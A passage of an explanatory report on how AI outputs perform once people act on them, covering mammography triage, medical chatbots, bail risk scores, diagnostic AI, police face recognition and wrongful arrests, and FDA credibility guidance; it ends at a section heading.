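This kind of triage removes a human check. Stroke alerts were supposed to leave the radiologist's reading in place, but in MASAI, a low score means that only one radiologist reads the mammogram, so no second radiologist can catch a tumor the first one overlooks. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes studies that instead add software to the two radiologists, so if the software misses a tumor, the patient still gets the usual care.

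Testing the software alone couldn't have shown whether removing the check was safe. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had used software to score the earlier mammograms of 429 women whose cancers appeared between screening rounds. The scores could show that the software sometimes marked a cancer that radiologists had missed, but not whether a radiologist would have acted on the mark, or whether one reader with software would miss cancers that two readers would have found.

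So the researchers tested the whole process by randomly assigning 105,934 women aged 40 to 74, half to software-supported screening and half to standard double reading. They later excluded 19. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define these as cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They include the cancers that a missing second reader might have caught.

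| Outcome | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates and the workload figure come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that also reports no significant rise in false positives. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval cancer rates from the final results, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026.

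*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the 12% fall in interval cancers, which several headlines reported, as nonsignificant. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers against 93, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial established *non-inferiority*, meaning that any increase in interval cancers was within a margin set in advance. That is the right test for removing a check, because the hospital needs to know that its patients are no worse off before it reassigns the second radiologist.

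### What the extra cancers show

The rise in detection is harder to interpret, because software-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. The remaining 1.2 may be tumors that double reading would have found at the next round, which would mean those women got earlier treatment. But some may be tumors that would never have caused trouble, and the women who had them would have been treated unnecessarily.

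The European panel takes the optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but a slow-growing tumor that would never have harmed anyone could look the same. The next screening rounds should help distinguish the two, because the number of cancers found in the double-reading group should catch up if the software mainly finds cancers earlier.

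The rise in sensitivity doesn't settle the question either. Sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, which was 6.4 out of 7.95 with the software and 5.0 out of 6.76 without it. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%, even if all the extra tumors were harmless.

The trial also can't separate the effects of its two changes. Software-supported readers saw marks on suspicious areas, and most mammograms had one reader instead of two. The marks may have more than made up for the loss of the second reader. A hospital that bought the routing without the marks couldn't count on the same results.

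The results also don't carry over to other ways of using AI in breast screening. The review describes two more prospective studies. In ScreenTrustCAD, software replaced one of the two radiologists, and detection was about the same. In Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, adding software raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. Averaging these two studies with MASAI gives a 13% rise in detection, but the review advises against using that figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

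MASAI tested one product, Transpara, with a cut-off between 9 and 10, in one country's screening program. A new version or a different population could change how many women score 10. If an update cut that share from 10% to 5%, radiologists would do 1,050 readings per 1,000 women, and the workload saving would rise from 45% to 47.5%. Managers would see that improvement within weeks, but any extra missed cancers might take up to two years to appear. Before switching versions, a hospital could run the new one on stored mammograms from women whose outcomes it knows, and count how many of those with cancer would no longer get a second reader. This wouldn't replace a trial, but it could catch a badly placed cut-off before it affected any woman.

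## When people act on the output: medical chatbots and pretrial risk scores

The MASAI trial tested radiologists and software together, but most evaluations of AI score only the software's output. When a person makes the final decision, developers often rely on that person to catch the software's mistakes. Researchers have tested whether this works when members of the public ask chatbots about symptoms and when judges use risk scores to make bail decisions.

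### Asking a chatbot whether to see a doctor

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors supplied the lists of relevant conditions.

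The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before answering. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and recommended the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

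The decision here is whether to seek care and how urgently. A developer who tested only whether the models could name the condition would have seen a score of 95% and missed that the models' advice on what to do was wrong almost half the time. The scoring also counts calling an ambulance for a cold and staying at home with bleeding around the brain as equal errors. Participants in every group tended to underestimate the urgency, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

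### Where the information was lost

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Recommended the right action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

When the chatbots had to rely on what participants told them, they mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 of every 100 conversations on average, compared with 95 of every 100 responses to the full scenario. In at least 34 of every 100 conversations, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition but the participant's final answer didn't include one.

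Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

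Participants then had to decide which suggestions to believe. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions. Since about two thirds of the suggestions were wrong, it would be unfair to blame participants for ignoring good advice.

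Tests without human participants didn't predict these failures. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

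The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the three models are old. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it's unclear whether people using them would do better too. The 2024 models already had almost no room to improve at naming conditions. A newer model could help people mainly by asking about symptoms they leave out and by giving clearer advice, which a test on complete scenarios doesn't measure. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine their symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic.

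### Judges with and without a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns these estimates into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,891 first arrests from a trial in which the judge saw the PSA's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases.

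Marking the judges' decisions is difficult because a decision to set bail is a mistake if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond, and nobody can observe that once the judge has set bail. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. (Cash bail isn't the same as detention, since some people pay it and go home. Others stay in jail even though the judge has released them, for instance because they need a psychiatric evaluation, as *Triage Score* (2026), which analyzes a Utah trial of the same tool, points out.)

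Randomization avoids part of the problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people, and N of them would stay out of trouble if released on a signature bond. Nobody knows N, but it should be about the same in both halves because assignment was random. The figures below are invented.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and stayed out of trouble | 590 | 580 |
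| Released and committed a new crime | 160 | 150 |
| Given cash bail unnecessarily | N − 590 | N − 580 |

Seeing the score led the judge to set unnecessary bail for 10 more people and to release 10 fewer who then committed a new crime. N cancels out, so the researchers can measure the change in both kinds of error without knowing the total number of either. The total number of errors is the same in both columns, so the score helped if unnecessary bail is half as bad as a new crime and did harm if it is twice as bad.

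No group in the trial followed the score automatically, so it is harder to estimate how well the score performs on its own. The researchers could still compare it with the judge's decisions, because the two can differ in accuracy only in cases where they disagree. These are the actual numbers for the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the score.

| | Score recommended a signature bond | Score recommended cash bail |
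|---|---|---|
| Judge chose a signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge chose cash bail | 89 | 149 |

In the 195 cases where only the score recommended bail, the judge released the person, so the researchers know what happened next. Suppose 20 of the 195 committed a violent crime. The score would have been right about those 20 and wrong about the other 175, which is 155 more errors than the judge made. In the 89 cases where only the judge wanted bail, nobody knows which was right. Across both groups, the score would have made between 66 more errors than the judge, if it was right in all 89 cases, and 244 more, if it was wrong in all of them. In the actual analysis, the researchers narrow this range with data from the other half of the trial and allow for chance.

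### What the bail trial found

Seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. It also changed few decisions. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and in about 75% after seeing it, and set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way. Among cases where the score recommended bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing it made the judge better at overruling it when it was wrong.

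Used alone, the score would have done worse than the judge. It recommended bail for about 36% of people, and following it would have led to much more unnecessary bail, especially for non-white arrestees. Its total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's when the outcome was violent crime. Llama 3, given the same information about each person, was also harsher than the judge.

The researchers also compared the judge with the score alone for harm ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the score alone was not clearly better at any of them. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better whenever unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing somebody who then committed such a crime, which corresponds to a decision threshold of 26% or more. But many people would say that a violent crime is far more than three times as bad as unnecessary bail, and for them the trial doesn't show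 whether the judge or the score is better. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only when unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date.

These results cover only the choice between a signature bond and cash bail in one county. They come from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. The method scores each decision only by what the person would have done on a signature bond, so it does not account for whether cash bail would have prevented a crime. Still, the trial is good evidence that showing a judge a risk score does not necessarily improve the judge's decisions, even if the judge is free to ignore it.

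### Scoring ChatGPT Health's advice directly

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health advice tool for the public, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent evaluation of the tool, which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February. They wrote 60 scenarios, and three doctors set the correct level of urgency for each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. According to TechBriefly (2026), the researchers ran each scenario under 16 sets of circumstances, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and access to insurance, which produced 960 responses.

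The tool did well on moderately urgent cases, but AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated that of 65% of non-urgent cases. Raising every recommendation by one level wouldn't fix this, because even more people with minor complaints would then seek unnecessary care.

Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the tool handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well. But it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Medical Economics notes that some responses identified the danger signs in their explanations but still advised waiting.

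The evaluation applies to the decision whether to go to an emergency department now, if the user describes the symptoms fully and follows the tool's recommendation. Real users might do better than the 52% suggests, because some would read the explanation and go to hospital anyway. They might also do worse if they left out symptoms, as the participants in the UK experiment did. The percentage is based on fewer than 60 separate emergencies, each repeated with small changes.

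### MAI-DxO and the simulated patient

Microsoft's MAI-DxO addresses a later decision, which condition a doctor should treat. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system uses a simulated panel of experts to choose questions and tests one step at a time, revising its working diagnosis as results come in. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

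*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. The system or the physician starts with a two- or three-sentence summary of the case. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full file and reveals a finding only if asked for it. If a requested test wasn't in the original case, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that ordering the test was a mistake. A second language model, the Judge, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5.

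A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores at least 4, because at or above that score the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. A diagnosis can therefore pass despite missing a minor detail, but not if it would substantially change the treatment. The pass mark is based on the treatment decision, even though nobody in the test treats a patient.

The Gatekeeper makes the test much more realistic than a multiple-choice exam, since the system has to gather the information it needs. That ability might also prevent some of the losses in the UK experiment, where the chatbots often didn't ask for missing symptoms. But the Gatekeeper answers in clinical language and never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question. Bean and colleagues found that their own simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones, so it would be unwise to assume that MAI-DxO would score 83% with frightened patients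 describing their own illness.

The physicians worked alone, without the specialists they could normally consult about a baffling case. Access to references raised their score by 14 percentage points, so the size of MAI-DxO's lead depends partly on what help the physicians get, though the lead is still very large. The study is good evidence that MAI-DxO can suggest diagnoses a generalist would miss, which would make it useful to a doctor who is stuck. The study didn't measure what the doctor would do with a suggestion, or whether the patient would recover sooner.

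### When human review lowers accuracy

Having a person check a strong system's output may make the resulting decisions worse. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better than either. In another study they cite, physicians with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

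Suppose a system gets 83 of 100 diagnoses right, and a doctor reviews them all. The doctor corrects 6 of the 17 mistakes but also overrules 10 of the 83 correct diagnoses. Together they get 79 right, so the review lowers accuracy even though it fixes about a third of the system's errors. The review is still worth keeping if, on average, correcting a mistake matters more than 1.67 times as much as overruling a correct diagnosis. That could easily be true if the doctor mostly catches dangerous treatments and the mistaken overrulings mostly lead to an extra blood test.

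The argument for removing the human is strongest when the system can work alone. Software can read an X-ray directly, so a hospital could in principle act on that reading. A chatbot needs somebody to describe the symptoms, and no real patient can supply the complete scenario that the models got in the UK experiment. Much of the performance gap between the models and their users in that experiment appeared before the users had any correct advice to reject. In the bail trial, the argument fails because the score alone did worse than the judge. A developer therefore needs evidence about the particular decision, whether the plan is to remove the human or rely on one.

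### Testing whether a human really decides

"A human makes the final decision" is a prediction about what people will do with an output, and the Dane County trial shows a practical way to test it. The researchers could obtain the score for everyone and randomize only whether the judge saw it. Because the judge still made every decision, such a trial could run even where the law wouldn't let software decide. A hospital could test a diagnostic system the same way by showing doctors its suggestions for half of the patients, then comparing the two groups' treatments and outcomes.

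Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO. EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. Replacing the Gatekeeper with real people would be a big improvement. But if the physicians don't see the system's assessment, the study can't show whether they would use it well. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, raised the same issue about another accurate diagnostic model in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). He thought the model might be ready for use, but that the open question was how to introduce it so that care improves.

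Trials of this kind are slow. The UK researchers finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in 2026, after developers had replaced the models. The evaluation of ChatGPT Health came out less than seven weeks after the launch. Fast tests of outputs are therefore worth running first, and a bad result can justify holding a product back. If a tool gives the wrong advice in half of emergencies even with a full description of the symptoms, its developer shouldn't need a trial with patients before fixing it. A good result is weaker evidence, because people may still leave out symptoms or choose the wrong suggestion.

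Human review also gets harder to test as systems improve, because the most informative cases are those where the output is wrong. If a system errs in 17% of 1,000 cases and doctors see its output in half of them, about 85 cases show whether they catch its mistakes. If it errs in 2%, only about 10 do. A hospital could include wrong outputs in a simulation, where they can't hurt anyone, though doctors who know they are in a test may check more carefully than on a busy ward. Police departments that treat a face-recognition match as only a lead similarly predict that their detectives will catch wrong matches.

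## Face recognition as a lead and as grounds for arrest

A detective with a picture of an unknown thief can search for the face in a police database. The picture is called the *probe*, and the database, often a collection of mugshots, is the *gallery*. Software scores how closely the probe resembles each face in the gallery and ranks the results. This is a *one-to-many* search, whereas face unlock on a phone compares one face with one stored face.

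In *Face Recognition* (2026), Grother, of the US standards agency NIST, describes two ways to run a face recognition search. In an "investigation", the software returns its best candidates, however low their scores, and a person reviews them. In "lights out" use, the software returns only candidates that score above a threshold, and the result is treated as correct. Police usually search for leads in the first way, so the software returns a top candidate even when the culprit isn't in the database.

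### How often the top candidate is right

Suppose the culprit is in the gallery in 60 of every 100 searches, and the software ranks the culprit first in 95% of those. The top candidate is then the culprit in 57 searches. In 3 more, the culprit is in the gallery but ranked lower. In the remaining 40, the top candidate is the wrong person because the culprit is not in the gallery.

The table shows how often the top candidate is right under other assumptions. All the percentages are invented except 99.94%, which comes from a recent test on mugshots.

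| Culprit is in the gallery | Ranked first 70% of the time | Ranked first 95% of the time | Ranked first 99.94% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of searches | 21% | 29% | 30% |
| 60% of searches | 42% | 57% | 60% |
| 90% of searches | 63% | 86% | 90% |

Nearly perfect software raises the 57% only to 60%, because no algorithm can find someone who isn't in the gallery. A detective usually doesn't know whether the gallery includes the culprit.

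A 57% chance is plenty for opening an inquiry. Following up the top candidate is worthwhile unless a wasted inquiry is more than about 1.3 times as bad as ignoring a correct lead, and checking an alibi may take only a few hours. But arresting every top candidate would mean arresting 43 innocent people for every 57 culprits. If arresting an innocent person is ten times as bad as leaving a culprit free for the time being, the decision threshold is 91%. (US law requires "probable cause" for an arrest, which courts have declined to define as a percentage.)

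A trained examiner can improve these odds by rejecting poor candidates. If the examiner rejects half of the wrong candidates and a tenth of the right ones, about 70% of the remaining leads are correct, which is still well short of 91%.

### NIST's tests and police photographs

The Japanese company NEC (2026) reports that, in NIST results dated February 2026, its software had an error rate of 0.06% on a gallery of 12 million people. In August, its French rival IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had taken first place in all of NIST's mugshot tests. NIST's miss rates count only searches for people who are in the gallery, so they help to estimate the 95% in the example but not the 60%.

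The photographs are also much better than most pictures of a crime. Most of the mugshots in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) are excellent because the person cooperated and an attendant was present. The best algorithms at that time missed about 0.1% of people in good portraits, but even the more accurate algorithms often missed more than 20% in pictures from self-service kiosks, where faces were often cut off at the edge or tilted down.

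Software has since improved on difficult images. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on video of people who weren't posing for the camera. The miss rate fell from 26% to 1% in a public space, and from 62% to 20% on news footage of celebrities, who often had their heads turned. But the galleries held only 4,800 and 935 people, respectively. The St. Louis police system holds more than 250,000 mugshots, so a wrong face is more likely to score well.

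A bad picture can also make the software give a high score to the wrong person. Grother shows an image of only 32 by 24 pixels that produced a high score for two different people. False matches are more common in some groups. At one fixed threshold, an algorithm in his talk wrongly matched about one in 1,550 pairs of young men born in Ghana, compared with one in 24,000 pairs born in Poland.

In the 2021 mugshot tests, the two best algorithms could find at least 95% of the people in the gallery with a score threshold that returned a false candidate in only one in 1,000 searches for people who weren't in it. If the culprit were in the gallery in 60% of searches, more than 99.9% of the candidates above that threshold would be correct. So a high score on a clear photograph is far better evidence than first place on a list, and a policy that treats every result as only a lead doesn't reflect that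 difference. But a department can't assume that the same threshold works on a dim frame from a security camera.

NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) notes that applications differ in their tolerance of false positives, whether a person reviews the output, how likely the person being searched for is to be in the gallery, and how serious an error would be. A police department can't settle any of these from a single NIST ranking. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told reporters that nobody had independently tested the software's accuracy in typical police use, where an officer searches with a poor image and picks one candidate from a list.

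### The arrest of Robert Williams

Many police departments say in their policies that a match is only an investigative lead. The St. Louis policy calls results "nonscientific" and tells officers not to base any decision on them alone. These rules serve the same purpose as the label on the stroke software, and officers have ignored them in much the same way.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a store. According to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, the software had wrongly flagged his driver's license photo. A state examiner had picked him from hundreds of candidates, and later testified that she "loved" how his facial hair and lips matched the thief's. Detectives put his picture in a photo lineup for a witness and obtained a warrant. His lawsuit, which ACLU's *Williams v. City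 of Detroit* summarizes, alleged that a detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the application. (The American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU, helped represent him.)

Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to new rules on searches, lineups and arrests. A federal court can enforce those rules for four years.

### Arrests without other evidence

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) is the broadest investigation of what police do with face recognition matches. Its reporters identified 75 departments that use the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 23 departments were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, mostly in breach of their own policies.

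The investigation shows that the practice was common among departments with usable records. It doesn't show that two thirds of arrests after a match lacked evidence, because a department counts even if it made only one such arrest. Not everyone arrested this way was innocent. In Florence, Kentucky, officers had arrested four people this way. One pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open.

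The reporters also found eight people police had wrongfully arrested after a match, seven of them Black. According to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025), officers failed to check alibis in six of the eight cases and failed to collect key evidence in five. In two, they ignored evidence that contradicted the match. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man.

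Eight is a minimum, and nobody can calculate an error rate from it. The Washington Post's earlier investigation, *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), found that police had arrested hundreds of people after matches, but many never learned of the software's role. An innocent person who doesn't know about the match can't easily challenge it, and reporters are unlikely to hear of the case.

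More cases have come to light since. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* counts at least fourteen publicly known ones. In June 2026, a Florida man sued several police agencies over his arrest (ABC News, *Man sues law enforcement*, 2026). A Tennessee woman who had spent six months in jail sued in September, alleging that North Dakota police treated a match as probable cause (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the same mistake in Florida.

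### Why a lineup adds so little

Police often check a match before making an arrest by showing the candidate's photo to a witness. But the software selected this person for looking like the culprit, so a witness who picks the face may be confirming only the resemblance.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches like those in the first example and show each top candidate to a witness. Of the candidates, 570 are culprits and 430 are innocent. The witnesses pick 60% of the culprits, or 342. If detectives had found the innocent suspects some other way, such as through a phone record, witnesses might pick only 5% of them, or about 22, and a pick would be right 94% of the time. But if the innocent candidates resemble the culprits so closely that witnesses pick half of them, or 215, a pick is right only 61% of the time. The lineup has then raised the chance of having the right person by just four percentage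 points, from 57% to 61%.

These rates are invented, but psychologists share this worry. Gary Wells, who studies eyewitness mistakes at Iowa State University, told the Post that the software may find someone so similar to the culprit that many people couldn't tell the two apart. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the result a "rigged lineup".

In the tuberculosis clinic, the second test looked for bacteria, so an old scar that caused a false positive in the X-ray software wouldn't necessarily cause one in the laboratory. Phone location data can provide a similarly independent check on a face match. If the data place 90% of culprits near the scene but only 2% of innocent candidates, a candidate whose phone was there is the culprit about 98% of the time.

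A detective who compares the two photographs again gets no independent evidence. Some departments told the Post that officers can judge whether two pictures show the same person, but people are not particularly good at telling apart strangers who look alike. Officers may also trust the software's ranking too much. In a 2012 study that the Post describes, fingerprint examiners made more false matches with prints near the top of a computer's list.

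The witness may be unreliable too. Christopher Gatlin became a suspect in an assault near St. Louis after detectives ran face recognition on a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The victim had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. He first pointed to another man in the lineup, but a detective prompted him until he chose Gatlin. That choice was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

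Even a correct match may not identify a criminal. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 check after face recognition software correctly identified him in bank footage. But the bank had sent police the wrong clip, and Vernau was an ordinary customer who had come to cash a $1,500 check. More accurate software would not have prevented his arrest, but checking the time of the transaction probably would have.

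### What police gain from a lead

Police credit face recognition with helping to solve many difficult cases. The best-known example is the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, after which prosecutors won more than 1,200 convictions. Investigators also gathered phone location data, social media posts and other evidence, so the total doesn't show how many of those people would have escaped conviction without the software. The investigation does show that police can use a match as one step in a case that produces plenty of other evidence.

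The software is probably most useful when detectives have a usable picture but no name, since without a search the inquiry may end. Even if only 57% of top candidates are right, a detective who checks 100 of them could find 57 culprits, and the 43 innocent people might never hear from the police if their alibis are easy to confirm. This is a strong argument for allowing searches, but only if the detective checks the candidates.

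### Whether the remedies work

Warnings alone have not reliably prevented wrongful arrests. In a letter to the Maryland State Police, the ACLU of Maryland points out that in most of the known wrongful arrests, officers had been warned that a face recognition match couldn't be the sole basis for probable cause. One problem is that "sole basis" still allows an arrest based on a match and a lineup, since the officer can say that the witness's identification is a second basis.

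Detroit's new rules bar police from arresting someone based only on a face recognition match and a lineup, according to the directive attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). Detectives need further reliable evidence, such as DNA, and two commanders must approve the arrest in writing. Detectives also need independent evidence before they can hold a lineup. The officer who runs it must not know which person is the suspect, and the witness must not learn that police used face recognition.

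Detroit limits searches to serious violent crimes and the highest degree of home invasion, so a shoplifting case like the one against Williams wouldn't qualify. The report on each lead must also state how many other photos of the candidate were in the gallery. If the gallery held six photos of the candidate and the software returned only one, its failure to return the other five is a reason to doubt the match. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on every lead, but this is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because all three look at the same faces.

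Detroit's police have since used the software much less. Deadline Detroit's *Detroit Police Department's use of facial recognition dramatically down* reports 28 uses in 2024, and Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports nine in 2025, down 91% from 2023. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists no searches that violated policy between January and mid-September of that year.

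BridgeDetroit reports that the department attributes the fall to policy changes that took effect in August 2024. Those changes can't be the whole explanation, since use must have started falling before then, perhaps because of the lawsuits. A 91% drop to nine implies about 100 searches in 2023. At that rate, police would have run nearly 60 by the end of July 2024, twice as many as they ran in that whole year. The counts also don't measure the evidence behind arrests. With nine searches a year, even a careless department might avoid a wrongful arrest through luck. And fewer searches mean fewer leads, so the drop may have left some crimes unsolved.

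Telling the defense about a match helps mainly after the arrest. Gatlin's public defender saw face recognition mentioned in the police report and challenged the identification. A judge threw it out after watching body-camera video of the lineup, and prosecutors dropped the charges, but this took more than two years. As of January 2025, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure. Detroit's police must now give prosecutors the search forms in every case that leads to charges, so defense lawyers are more likely to see them.

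An audit can find older cases that nobody challenged. Detroit agreed to review arrests and warrants that followed a match between 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors wherever the only support was a match or a match plus a lineup. Detroit had a log of its searches, but few departments keep one, so auditors elsewhere might have nothing to examine.

Courts may do more than department policies to change officers' behavior. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom a Florence detective had arrested for check fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated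 conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to shield the detective from personal liability. Florence already had a policy of treating matches only as leads, but the risk of paying damages gives officers a better reason to follow such a policy. The ruling comes from a single trial court, though, and Osorio still has to prove his case.

Some critics want a complete ban. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, argues that the technology is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is accurate. Corroboration rules don't address that objection, because it doesn't depend on the error rate. A ban would prevent wrongful arrests based on face recognition if police obeyed it, but it would also give up leads that careful detectives use well. Detroit's approach keeps those leads and seems the better choice for a department that enforces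 it. The case for a ban is much stronger for departments that already ignore their own policies.

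## US and EU rules that grade an output by its weight in a decision

Detroit police need other reliable evidence besides a face recognition match to arrest someone. Some regulators apply a more gradual version of this rule, in which an AI output needs less testing if other evidence also supports the decision. The most detailed version is in the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which advises companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. When the FDA wrote it, the agency had handled more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016.

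The FDA guidance doesn't cover drug discovery, or paperwork that has no effect on patients or study results. It isn't binding, and in July 2026 the US health department's database still listed it as a draft.

### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA uses *credibility* to mean trust, backed by evidence, in how a model performs in one particular context of use. A company establishes it in seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
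2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that bears on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

*Model risk* combines two ratings, *model influence* and *decision consequence*. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely that harm is. The risk rating therefore applies to each use of a model rather than to the model as a whole.

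The FDA adapted this grid from ASME V&V40, an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, had published a similar grid for medical software in 2014. The forum's grid grades software by how serious the patient's condition is and by whether the output is used to treat or diagnose, to guide care, or only to inform it. The FDA's separate classes for radiology alerts and diagnostic software follow much the same logic.

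### Changing the model's role

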